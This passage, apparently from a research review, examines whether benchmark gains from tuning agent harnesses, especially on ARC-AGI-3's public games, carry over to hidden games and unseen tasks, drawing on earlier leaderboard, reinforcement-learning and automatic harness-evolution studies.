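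Recht and colleagues suggest a related reason. A neural network can in principle represent almost any rule, but researchers train each one with similar methods on a fixed set of training images and discard it if it does badly on those. Only a small, restricted group of networks therefore reaches the test set, and few of them are likely to fit the test images by accident. Acting only on clear improvements, a habit Blum and Hardt likened to their Ladder, may also have limited overfitting.

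Recht and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations mattered most. Mania and colleagues think that several of them probably work together.

### Earlier experience with games

Researchers who built game-playing agents worried about this kind of overfitting long before language models could play games. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two forms of it in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In data overfitting, an agent's learned behaviour fits only the examples it saw, while in environment overfitting, the learning method itself fits only the environment its designers tested it in. For example, an agent could "win" at Mountain Car, a standard exercise about driving out of a valley, by starting with the best solution already stored.

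They argue that the danger is greater with simulators than with ordinary datasets, because designers can try as many ideas as they like and gradually learn everything about the test. They add that the resulting bias is "typically implicit and unintentional". They also warn that not all specialisation is a fault. Fitting a method to helicopters is good design if the method is meant only for helicopters. It becomes overfitting when the method suits the helicopters in the test at the expense of the others it was meant for.

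Whiteson and colleagues propose testing agents on environments the designer has not seen. If the method for generating these environments is public, anyone can run the test, but agents may overfit to the generator. Keeping the generator secret as well gives better protection but requires a trusted third party. In their demonstration, they tried 3,024 configurations of each of three learning methods on 25 environments, then ran only the best configuration of each method on 100 new ones. ARC-AGI-3 has similar numbers, with 25 public and 110 hidden games, but its games are much less alike than these environments, which were variations of three simple exercises.

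Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues made a similar division in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which presents a collection of Atari video games for testing AI. They designed and tuned their agents on five games, then tested them on 50 others, mostly picked at random. Ideally, they wrote, developers should use the second group only once and change nothing afterwards.

One of Bellemare and colleagues' five methods, DISCO, tries to separate moving objects from the background and track their position and speed. This approach seems sensible for any video game and isn't specific to one. DISCO did reasonably well on the five development games but much worse on the others. In Asterix, one of the development games, it scored 755, while the other methods scored between 860 and 987. In Zaxxon, which was new, it scored 70, while the others scored between 304 and 3,365. Bellemare and colleagues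 concluded that DISCO was less robust than the other methods, which they would have had much less reason to suspect without the unseen games. They tuned all five methods on the same games, so tuning alone does not explain why DISCO did so poorly on the new ones.

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, used unseen games as its main test. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that entrants could practise on public games and submit agents to a hidden validation set for preliminary rankings. The organisers then chose the winner using another hidden set of ten games, and they designed new games for each event. The best agents rarely won more than about half of their games. Researchers proposed many improvements to the standard methods, but the large majority helped only in some games or with some settings.

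In the 2018 contest for learning agents, developers could train on two levels of each of three games, and the organisers tested on three hidden levels. In the first game, a sample agent called DQN did well only on the first hidden level, which closely resembled one of the training levels. It scored 61.5 there, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two, about the same as an agent that pressed buttons at random. A hidden level was therefore a poor test when it looked like a public one.

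Some designs also seem to carry over to new games. YOLOBOT, an agent that chooses among several strategies depending on the game, won four of the eight single-player planning contests between 2014 and 2018. Its developers could not have fitted it to each new set of games in advance.

### How far the reassurance extends to harnesses

Harness development on ARC-AGI-3 lacks most of the conditions that protected the older leaderboards from overfitting. A score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point, while an average over 25 games is accurate only to within about 14 points, given the variation seen for Claude Opus 4.8. Counting levels instead of games would not help much, because levels of the same game share their rules, much as the brain recordings in the Kaggle outlier came from the same seven people. In size, ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the contests that Roelofs and colleagues set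 aside than to those where they found little overfitting.

Harness developers also learn much more from each run. Kaggle entrants could see the unlabelled test items, but the only feedback they got from the contest was their overall public score. ImageNet researchers could look at individual test photographs, but they trained their models on a separate set, and fixing a few mistakes would hardly change a score based on 50,000 images. With 25 games and full logs, a developer can visibly raise the score by fixing a single failure, and the fix can be any code that runs. The restriction on candidates that Recht and colleagues describe is therefore much weaker, although variants of a harness still share a model and most of their code.

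The stable rankings on ImageNet are also weaker evidence than they seem that harness rankings would hold on new games. Almost everyone tuned to the same ImageNet test images, so any inflation was probably similar for closely ranked models. But a developer who compares a harness with its base harness is comparing one tuned to the public games with one that may not have been. That is closer to GSM1k, where a Phi model could score as well on the old problems as a model that had memorised less, then fall behind it on the new ones.

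## Do harnesses built on some games work on others?

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation ran a small test of whether harnesses built on some games work on others. It hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the full public set.

### The Duke trial

A team at Duke University built one of the harnesses. Past grids quickly fill a model's context window, so the team let the model write Python code to search the record of its actions and retrieve only what it needed. With this harness, the model solved all three development games in about as many actions as people take.

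On the full public set, the foundation found "extreme bimodal performance" and gave two examples, both with Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of a game called TR87, the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that models can perceive the games and use the interface well enough, since the right harness let Opus 4.6 solve TR87. It also concluded that the performance of specially engineered harnesses on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments".

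The examples support the first conclusion but not the second. The Duke team developed its harness on ls20, ft09 and vc33, not on TR87 or BP35. The harness still raised the score on TR87 from zero to nearly perfect, which is a clear case of transfer. The two results show only that transfer was uneven. To show that gains on seen games don't carry over, the foundation would have to compare the average gain on the three development games with the average gain on the other 22, and its paper doesn't give those averages.

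The Duke team developed its harness on three games that did not include TR87, so the harness's gain on TR87 did generalise from those games. An article on the website Noqta says that a harness engineered for specific public games scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, and concludes that gains from such tuning "do not generalise at all".

The zero on BP35 may say more about the game than about the harness. Zeng and colleagues published scores for each game in Schema, the harness in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program:

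| Model and harness | TR87 | BP35 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no harness | 0.0 (variant) | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Duke harness | 97.1 (variant) | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Schema | 100.0 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort, Schema | 100.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort, Schema | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, Schema | 100.0 | 93.5 |

BP35 was the lowest-scoring of the 25 games in three of the four Schema runs, even though those runs used newer models and the game was already public. An older model could easily fail it even in a harness that wasn't overfitted.

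Even a completely general harness, tuned to no particular game, would help more in some games than in others. Fox and colleagues, the Duke team, later developed their approach into PRO-LONG and compared it with the same coding agent without its memory log. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100 in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 without it. In sb26 and cd82, the current board shows most of what the player needs, and both versions did well, so the log added little.

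### A launch-day result

Arcgentica, a harness by the company Symbolica in which one agent delegates work to several others, gives a better indication of how much carries over to other games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Arcgentica had also solved the three games that were public before the launch. On launch day, Symbolica ran it with Opus 4.6 on all 25 public games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08%, compared with 0.25% for the model alone. The harness completed seven games, so at least four were not among the original three.

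Arcgentica's average score of 36.08 across the 25 games amounts to a total of 902 points. If the three earlier games all received the maximum score of 100, they contributed 300 of those points, and the other 22 games averaged about 27. If the three scored less than 100, the others averaged more. So Arcgentica added an average of at least about 27 points on the newer games, assuming that the model alone scored close to zero on them too. But its average score on those games may also have been more than 70 points lower than on the three earlier ones.

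This estimate assumes that Symbolica didn't tune Arcgentica to the other 22 games, which it had little time to do because it published on launch day. The drop also doesn't measure overfitting precisely, because the newer games may have been harder for Opus 4.6. Still, much of the benefit carried over to other games.

The Duke team's idea of searching the full history with code also continued to work. In PRO-LONG, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on all 25 games with a limit of 500 actions per game. Adding the log raised three models' scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points. But by then the team could study all the public games, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a launch-day result.

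### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Later in 2026, several other harnesses scored at or near 100% on the public games, as Tycho had. NVIDIA built AVO, a coding agent with long-term memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it stops making progress. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that combines PRO-LONG's design with the company's own agent-building software kit. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) presents a system in which agents can learn from manuals written by other agents. Another NVIDIA project, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), uses agents written as ordinary Python objects.

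| Harness | Model | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100.00 |
| ARC-AGI-Arcade | GPT-5.6 | 100.00 |
| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 | 99.95 |
| Schema | Claude Fable 5 | 99.2 |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Fable 5 | 94.6 |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1 |

VISTA also completed all 183 levels of the public games with Opus 5. Its developers reported that this took 7,542 actions, which NVIDIA compares with 6,624 for AVO.

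None of these results includes a score on hidden games. NVIDIA says so explicitly, and later added an editor's note to its post to make this clearer. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports scores near the maximum, but describes them as saturation of the public set only. The ARC Prize Foundation has run GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, but its post on that model describes the tools the model built there without giving a score.

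Most developers present their harnesses as general. Strands Agents says it used "the same minimal harness that developers ship to production every day". NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up code for graphics processors and says it connected the same agent to the games through a different interface. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that writes its own memories and skills and had already played parts of two Pokémon games without hand-crafted tools.

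Such a history is useful evidence, because nobody could have fitted AVO's core to ARC-AGI-3 while using it on graphics code. But each team also has to write a layer that connects its agent to the games. Strands Agents' published code includes a runner for ARC-AGI-3 that saves each board to a file, adds it to a log and reminds the model if it hasn't written down its next actions. PRO-LONG's instructions include a note that most games have a step budget or timer that resets the level, and a suggestion to look for connected shapes that might be the player, walls or goals. The note about timers doesn't name a game, but someone who had never seen the games would have had no reason to write it. It may also help on the hidden games if most of them have timers, but it would be useless outside this kind of benchmark.

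Some of these harnesses are also based on others. Strands Agents built on PRO-LONG, which was itself based on the Duke harness, and NVIDIA based parts of AVO's interface on VISTA. A choice that one team made after studying the public games can therefore end up in another team's harness, even if the second team never looks at a game. This makes several near-perfect scores weaker evidence of a general method than they would be if the teams had worked separately.

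Bedi's results include a more direct transfer of knowledge about the games. After GPT-5.6 had scored 100, the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that manuals written by one model can help another play these games, but Gemini's score doesn't measure how well it learns an unfamiliar game.

### How much of the score comes from the harness?

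NVIDIA and Strands Agents both compare their results with Opus 5's official score of about 30% (30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues list it as a score on the semi-private games, so the scores being compared differ in both the harness and the games. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference in scores as AVO's contribution, but Strands Agents presents it as evidence of "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

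The experiments with Schema allow a better comparison because they used the same public games throughout. Zeng and colleagues tested each model in the benchmark's basic harness, in a standard coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) and in Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% in Codex and 96.7% in Schema, compared with the official 13.3%. Codex, which OpenAI sells for general programming, therefore accounted for about 49 of the 83 points gained. Schema's own design added the other 34, which would include any gain from its developers tuning it to the public games. Across the four model configurations, Schema scored 34.4 to 40.7 points higher than the coding agent.

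To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes reduced the score to 58.8%, and removing the step-by-step check of predictions during play reduced it to 52.4%. In one level of ls20, for example, fuel stations work only once. Without the check, the agent assumed it could reuse them and took 42 more actions after its prediction first failed, until it ran out of energy. Stopping when a prediction fails is a sensible rule for almost any game, but the size of the benefit on other games is uncertain because Zeng and colleagues measured it on public games and did not set any aside for a final test.

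Scores also depend on the model. In Schema, Fable 5 won all 25 games, while Opus 4.8 won 22. When a harness gets a perfect score with one model, much of that score may be due to the model.

Newer models may also have seen the games during training. According to Zeng and colleagues' list, the training data for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol end in January or February 2026, before the benchmark's launch in March, while Opus 5's continue until May. Prior exposure is therefore more likely to have affected the scores of AVO, VISTA and Strands Agents than Schema's. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* hid the names of the games, but a model may still recognise a game from its appearance or behaviour.

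A company can also train a model on puzzles of the same general type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5 but notes there is no proof that Anthropic trained it on the exact games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5. If some of Opus 5's strength on ARC-AGI-3 comes from practice with its format, a harness built around the model will benefit from that practice too.

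### Keeping the better of two attempts

Some of the published scores also benefit from repeated attempts. Schema's launch page, as quoted in a forum comment by westurner, reported a score of 99% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fox and colleagues point out that this counts the better of up to two attempts at each game.

Taking an agent's best attempt at each game can raise its score more than taking its best complete run. Suppose an agent plays two games twice, scoring 100 and 0 in the first run and 0 and 100 in the second. Each run averages 50, but the best attempts at each game average 100.

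Fox and colleagues measured this effect for their own harness, PRO-LONG. With Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions per game, a single run averaged 94.6, and keeping the better of two attempts raised this to at least 97.4. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions, single runs averaged 41.2, and the best of five attempts at each game averaged 60.1. The effect was much larger with GPT-5.5 because its lower average left more room for improvement and it had five attempts instead of two.

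For Schema, the later paper reports 99.2% with Fable 5 alone and 86.1% with Opus 4.8 alone, so the near-perfect score did not depend on combining the two models. But the paper's figures also suggest that results can vary between runs. With Opus 4.8, the full harness averaged 84.8 on ten games in the main test but 72.9 on the same games in an experiment that also tested the harness with parts removed. The experiment's limit of 2,000 actions cannot easily explain the difference, because in the main test the agent had cleared all its levels in these games within that limit. Chance most likely explains much of the 12-point difference.

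### Tests outside ARC-AGI-3

Some teams have also tested their harnesses on other benchmarks. The most detailed results are again for Schema. Zeng and colleagues ran it with GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one of these games, the player enters strings of letters, learns which ones the rule accepts and then takes a quiz, losing a life for each wrong answer. Averaged over three runs, the number of games won out of 21 was:

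| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

DiG-bench came out in August 2026, after Schema's first release, so its games could not have influenced the original design. But the researchers may have changed the harness since then, and they tested it only on the benchmark's public games, not on its 49 private ones. They also compared Schema with a basic harness instead of a coding agent, so the results don't separate the effect of Schema's design from the general benefit of being able to write code.

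A second test ran GPT-6 Astra in both Schema and Codex on MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms in which the player solves puzzles to collect gems. After 20,673 actions, the model had collected 30 gems and visited 133 rooms in Schema, compared with 23 gems and 113 rooms in Codex. The comparison involves only one run of each, but it suggests that Schema also helps in an environment quite unlike ARC-AGI-3's small grids.

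PRO-LONG's results on NetHack provide similar evidence. Over five games in a row, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with its log and 13.5% without it. The log helped only a little in the first game, when the model had no earlier experience to search.

These tests make it unlikely that Schema and PRO-LONG work only on the 25 public games. But they can't show how much of the harnesses' score gain on those games would carry over to the hidden ones, because a harness could combine a useful general method with several choices that help only on the games its developers studied.

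### OpenAI's two settings

The two settings that OpenAI described in July 2026 provide the best evidence that an improvement found on the public games can carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol's low official scores, including 7.8% on the semi-private games, had surprised the company because the same model had finished much longer video games.

Keeping the model's private reasoning between moves and using compaction raised its public score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI's researchers recommend comparing models with the settings that companies use in their own products, because a benchmark also measures the harness and settings around a model.

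In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model's visible reply carries over to the next turn but its private reasoning does not, so it has to write anything it will need later in the reply. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its own company's features for long conversations. Astra used the same two features that OpenAI had turned on for Sol.

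| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The gain was at least 35 points at every effort level, while repeated runs usually differ by only a few points. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean much less. For example, chance could easily explain the difference between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort.

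OpenAI's researchers found the two settings by studying attempts at ARC-AGI-3, and the settings then produced a large gain on games that ordinary developers could not see. This makes it very unlikely that the settings helped Sol only because they suited the 25 public games. There is also evidence from another company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, which *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists as scoring 79.26 in the Standard harness and 97.72 in the Provider Adapter harness.

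### What the change of model leaves open

Sol gained 25 points on the public games, and Astra gained 36 points at maximum effort on the semi-private games. OpenAI did not report Sol's score on the semi-private games with the two settings, so we don't know how much of Sol's gain would have carried over. Some of those 25 points could depend on the particular public games, even though the settings clearly help on others.

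The two gains are also hard to compare because the models started from different scores. In the Standard harness, Astra was 37.3 points short of 100, and the Provider Adapter harness closed almost all of that gap. Sol was 86.7 points short, and the settings closed less than a third of its gap. Access to its earlier reasoning was apparently enough for Astra to solve nearly every game, while Sol still failed at many.

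Astra may also depend more on these features than earlier models did. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it is unfamiliar to them. The difference between the two columns may therefore partly reflect a poor fit between Astra and the Standard harness. Astra's training data extend to April 2026, so practice on similar puzzles could also have raised its scores, but probably in both harnesses.

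The Provider Adapter harness added 61.5 points even with no reasoning effort, a setting where there should be little or no private reasoning to keep. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for much of that gain. The foundation's test compares two complete harnesses, so it doesn't measure how much each feature contributes.

The foundation and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use to judge a model. The foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also gives all companies the same conditions. OpenAI prefers tests that match how people use its models. The foundation now publishes both scores because it considers how well a model performs with its company's own features a separate but legitimate question.

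This fix is also more likely to transfer than most harness changes would be, because OpenAI's researchers only had to turn on two existing features to correct an obvious defect. A developer who writes a new memory rule with several adjustable thresholds has many more ways to fit it to the public games.

### Contests on hidden games

ARC Prize's contests measure performance on hidden games, but mostly with different kinds of agents. In the 2025 preview contest, developers could see three games and the organisers scored their agents on three others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that StochasticGoose came first on the hidden games with 12.58% and 18 completed levels, and Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71% and 13 levels.

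StochasticGoose used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, while Blind Squirrel built a map of the states it had reached. Both explored as widely as they could to find a winning sequence, and neither relied on a language model to reason about the rules. The winners' page doesn't list their scores on the three public games, so it doesn't show how much their performance dropped on the hidden ones. Comparing their scores with the Duke and Symbolica harnesses' success on the public preview games would also be misleading, because those harnesses used much more capable models.

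The 2026 Kaggle contest has the same limitation. Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, scored 16.53 on the hidden games, far below AVO's and Schema's scores on the public games. But entrants have no internet access during scoring, so they cannot use Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra through an API. The difference in scores therefore reflects the available models as well as the games.

Comparing one agent's scores on both sets would be more informative. The closest thing to this is ARC Prize's remark, in its milestone announcement, that one winner's local checks had predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

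## What happens when an AI does the tuning?

A coding agent can do the work of a harness developer. It reads the scores and transcripts from the last test, edits the harness, runs the tasks again and repeats. Researchers call this automatic harness evolution. The model that performs the tasks stays the same.

Automation makes this kind of development fast and overfitting easier to study. Gelman and Loken's forking paths are hard to measure in people, because a developer who has studied 25 games cannot forget them and start again with others. But researchers can start a coding agent from the same harness several times, changing its tasks or switching off one part of its routine, and they have a file for every version it tried.

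### How the loop works

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave the developer's job to Claude Code. Their system saves the code, scores and transcripts of every harness it tests. In each round, the agent searches these files for the causes of earlier failures and writes new versions. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

Transcripts make the search much more effective. On a set of text classification tasks, the best harness scored 56.7% when the agent could read transcripts and 41.3% when it could read only earlier code and scores. Both scores come from the tasks used for the search, so some of the difference could be overfitting.

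In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent records each edit separately and predicts which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break. Human developers rarely attempt this. The next round tests the predictions, and the system undoes edits that didn't work. The agent could usually explain why an edit should help, and it foresaw 51% of the tasks that its edits fixed, compared with 11% for random guessing. It foresaw only 11% of the tasks that newly failed, compared with 5% for guessing.

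Both teams tuned a harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and reported its score on the same tasks, which are command-line jobs such as recovering passwords or setting up a web server. The score of Lin and colleagues' harness rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds. Lee and colleagues' harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two existing harnesses their search started from. That lead is one or two tasks out of 89, and it could be luck from choosing the best of dozens of similar harnesses.

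Lee and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and call it standard practice, arguing that the benchmark is too small to split without weakening the search. They looked for overfitting by reading the code and searching it for text copied from particular tasks. Like the content rules for community leaderboards, this check can find explicit tuning but not implicit tuning.

Lin and colleagues tested their harness with other models and found gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points, which they take as evidence that it contains general engineering experience. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks, and a harness fitted to those tasks could help any model with them. For example, one lesson in the harness's memory concerns cancelling queued jobs, and one of the 89 tasks is called "cancel-async-tasks". On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 new tasks, the harness scored 75.6% and the starting harness scored 75.2%,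 a difference of two tasks.

### Splitting Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues ran the missing experiment by applying Lin and colleagues' method to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, starting from a harness with a single command-line tool. They disabled the part of the method that looks up existing harness designs, so that any gain would come from test feedback.

First they tuned and tested the harness on all 89 tasks. Then they divided the tasks into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Each search lasted five rounds, and each result is an average of two runs:

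| Model | Tuned and tested on all 89 tasks | Tested on 34 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% → 73.0% (+3.1) | 63.3% → 64.5% (+1.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% → 78.6% (+2.7) | 72.1% → 72.1% (0.0) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% → 57.4% (+0.5) | 54.4% → 53.0% (−1.4) |
| Average | 67.6% → 69.7% (+2.1) | 63.2% → 63.2% (0.0) |

Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 did not help. It then scored 0.3 points below the starting harness on the unseen tasks.

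Wang and colleagues' data are too limited to establish their conclusion that the method has a strong tendency to overfit. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 points each amount to about one attempt. If all attempts were independent, the average change across the three models would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Using the same tasks before and after reduces the error somewhat, but a real gain of 2 points could still have come out as zero. The gain on the full benchmark is also small compared with the noise. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unchanged starting harness scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in another.

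The edits don't settle the question either. The agent typically changed the harness shared by all tasks by adding advice to produce output early, copy fragile files before changing them and recheck the instructions before finishing. This general advice may have suited the 45 tasks by chance, or the models may not have needed it.

Wang and colleagues' other comparison is more damaging to the method, because changing the harness worked no better than trying again with the same one. Five rounds of harness evolution use about as much computing power as five attempts at every task, so the researchers also gave the model five attempts with the unchanged harness. It solved 82.0% of the 89 tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% when the harness changed between attempts.

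The 82.0% and the evolved harness's 69.7% are not directly comparable, although both appear as the main score for their method. The 82.0% was obtained by using the benchmark's own tests to pick out a successful attempt, while the 69.7% is the success rate for a single attempt. In another experiment, the models chose the best of their five attempts without access to the tests. They averaged 72.3%, compared with 68.2% for one attempt and 67.4% for harness evolution.

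### Where gains did carry over

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, found much larger gains on unseen tasks. Nine models took turns as the developer, with up to 20 rounds to improve a harness for a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test it on 160 visible tasks, and the researchers then ran the final version on 448 others. The best developer was GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Unseen tasks | Starting harness | Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol | Built by people |
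|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained overall. The starting harness had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some. Almost any search task benefits from such tools, so this improvement depended little on the particular 160 tasks. Office work had no equally obvious gap, and the gain there was only 3.2 points.

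Huang and colleagues also chose their tasks in a way that favours large gains. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses and preferred those on which the better harnesses scored higher. The 12 harnesses had been developed by AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the two top scorers in the final results. The kinds of changes that these models tend to make therefore raise scores on both the visible and the unseen tasks.

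There were still signs of overfitting. The researchers recorded each developer's best score so far on the visible tasks and averaged it over the 20 rounds. For all nine developers, this average was 0.3 to 7.8 points higher than the final score on the unseen tasks. The two sets came from a random split within each level of difficulty, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the gap is probably due to luck in the best visible scores, and some developers made their harness worse in later rounds.

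Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, found gains on unseen tasks from several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each of five rounds, the agent saw 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, and it never worked on the same task twice. The system kept each new version of the harness as long as it ran properly, whatever its score. This avoids selecting a version that scored highest by luck, though an agent can still write rules that suit only the transcripts it has read. Xu also limited how many lines of code the agent could add, because earlier versions without a limit had accumulated patterns that held only for single tasks.

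On unseen tasks from the five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 4.95 points and GLM-5.3's gained 5.26, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Xu repeated the whole process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, with final scores of 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna ended up with a harness worse than the one it started with.

The improvement was largest on Terminal-Bench, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. However, Xu used newer models and more varied tasks. The starting harness was also only 49 lines long, with no time limit for commands and no way to shorten long outputs, so it had general defects to repair. After five rounds, the harnesses were about as good as Codex and Claude Code. Similarly, in *DarwinX* (2026), an automatically developed harness solved 28 of 41 unseen terminal tasks, while Claude Code solved 27 with the same model. Automatic development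 seems to reliably add features that good harnesses already have, but there is less evidence that its further refinements carry over to unseen tasks.

Meta-Harness also produced some gains on new material. Its text classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, compared with 70.2% for the best existing method. In another experiment, the agent developed a way to look up similar solved problems for a model working on olympiad maths. On 200 unseen problems, accuracy was 4.7 points higher than with no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary keyword search.

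### Learning one family of tasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, aimed for a specialised harness from the start. For each of two benchmarks, they used 200 tasks for training, 50 for checking edits during development and 50 for the final test. An AI developer model repaired several failures at a time and could change only the parts of the program that had run during those failures. If an edit lowered the success rate on the 50 checking tasks, the system undid it. The developer model never saw results from the final 50 tasks.

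| Benchmark | Model | Standard tool-using agent | Li and colleagues' harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% |

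With 50 test tasks, most of these scores have a margin of error of 7 to 13 points. The gain for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus could therefore be chance, but the two largest gains on WebArena-Verified are too large to be chance.

BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of the website benchmark that STeP once led. In both, the training and test tasks are very similar. The WebArena harness contains separate procedures for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, much like STeP. It succeeded about as often with a tiny model as with one roughly 30 times larger, probably because ordinary code handled much of each task. The results on unseen tasks show that these procedures work for new requests of the same kinds, which is what Li and colleagues wanted. By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, a claim about the web at large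 would require testing on unfamiliar websites.

The checking tasks appear to have mattered a lot. In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, the full method solved 36% of the final tasks. It solved 22% without the check, and 28% when it repaired one failure at a time. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and the difference between 36% and 28% is just four tasks.

Gains from tuning a harness can be smaller on tasks that are less similar to the ones it was tuned on. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an AI tuned a harness on three tasks about optimising computer systems. The harness improved most on those three, improved less on other tasks of the same type, and showed no clear gain on unrelated types.

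The form of the edits matters too. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tuned an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks and then added 10 new ones. One method, GEPA, expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103, mostly with lessons named after individual tasks. Its success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the old tasks, but the published totals imply that it fell from 50% to 35% on the new ones. Another method, Meta-Harness, fixed general faults, such as the handling of badly formed commands. It gained only 4 points on the old tasks but about 20 on the new ones. With two attempts at each of the 10 new tasks, one attempt changes the success rate by 5 points, so these results are more useful as an illustration than a measurement. The team also works for the company that makes a third method, which performed best overall.

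ARC-AGI-3's games are designed to have little in common, so they are a harder case than new requests on a familiar website. The closest evidence comes from Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, where about a third of the average gain on five games carried over to twenty others.

### Changing the harness during a game

Wang and colleagues also tested a different use of automatic editing on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Instead of developing one harness for all the games, they let the agent change its harness while it played. Every game began with the same files, and the agent had up to 2,000 actions. They built this experiment on VISTA, the harness for visual puzzles, and compared three versions:

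| What the agent could change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, tools and other parts of the harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Opus 4.8, the version that could change the most beat the fixed one on 19 games, tied on two and lost on four.

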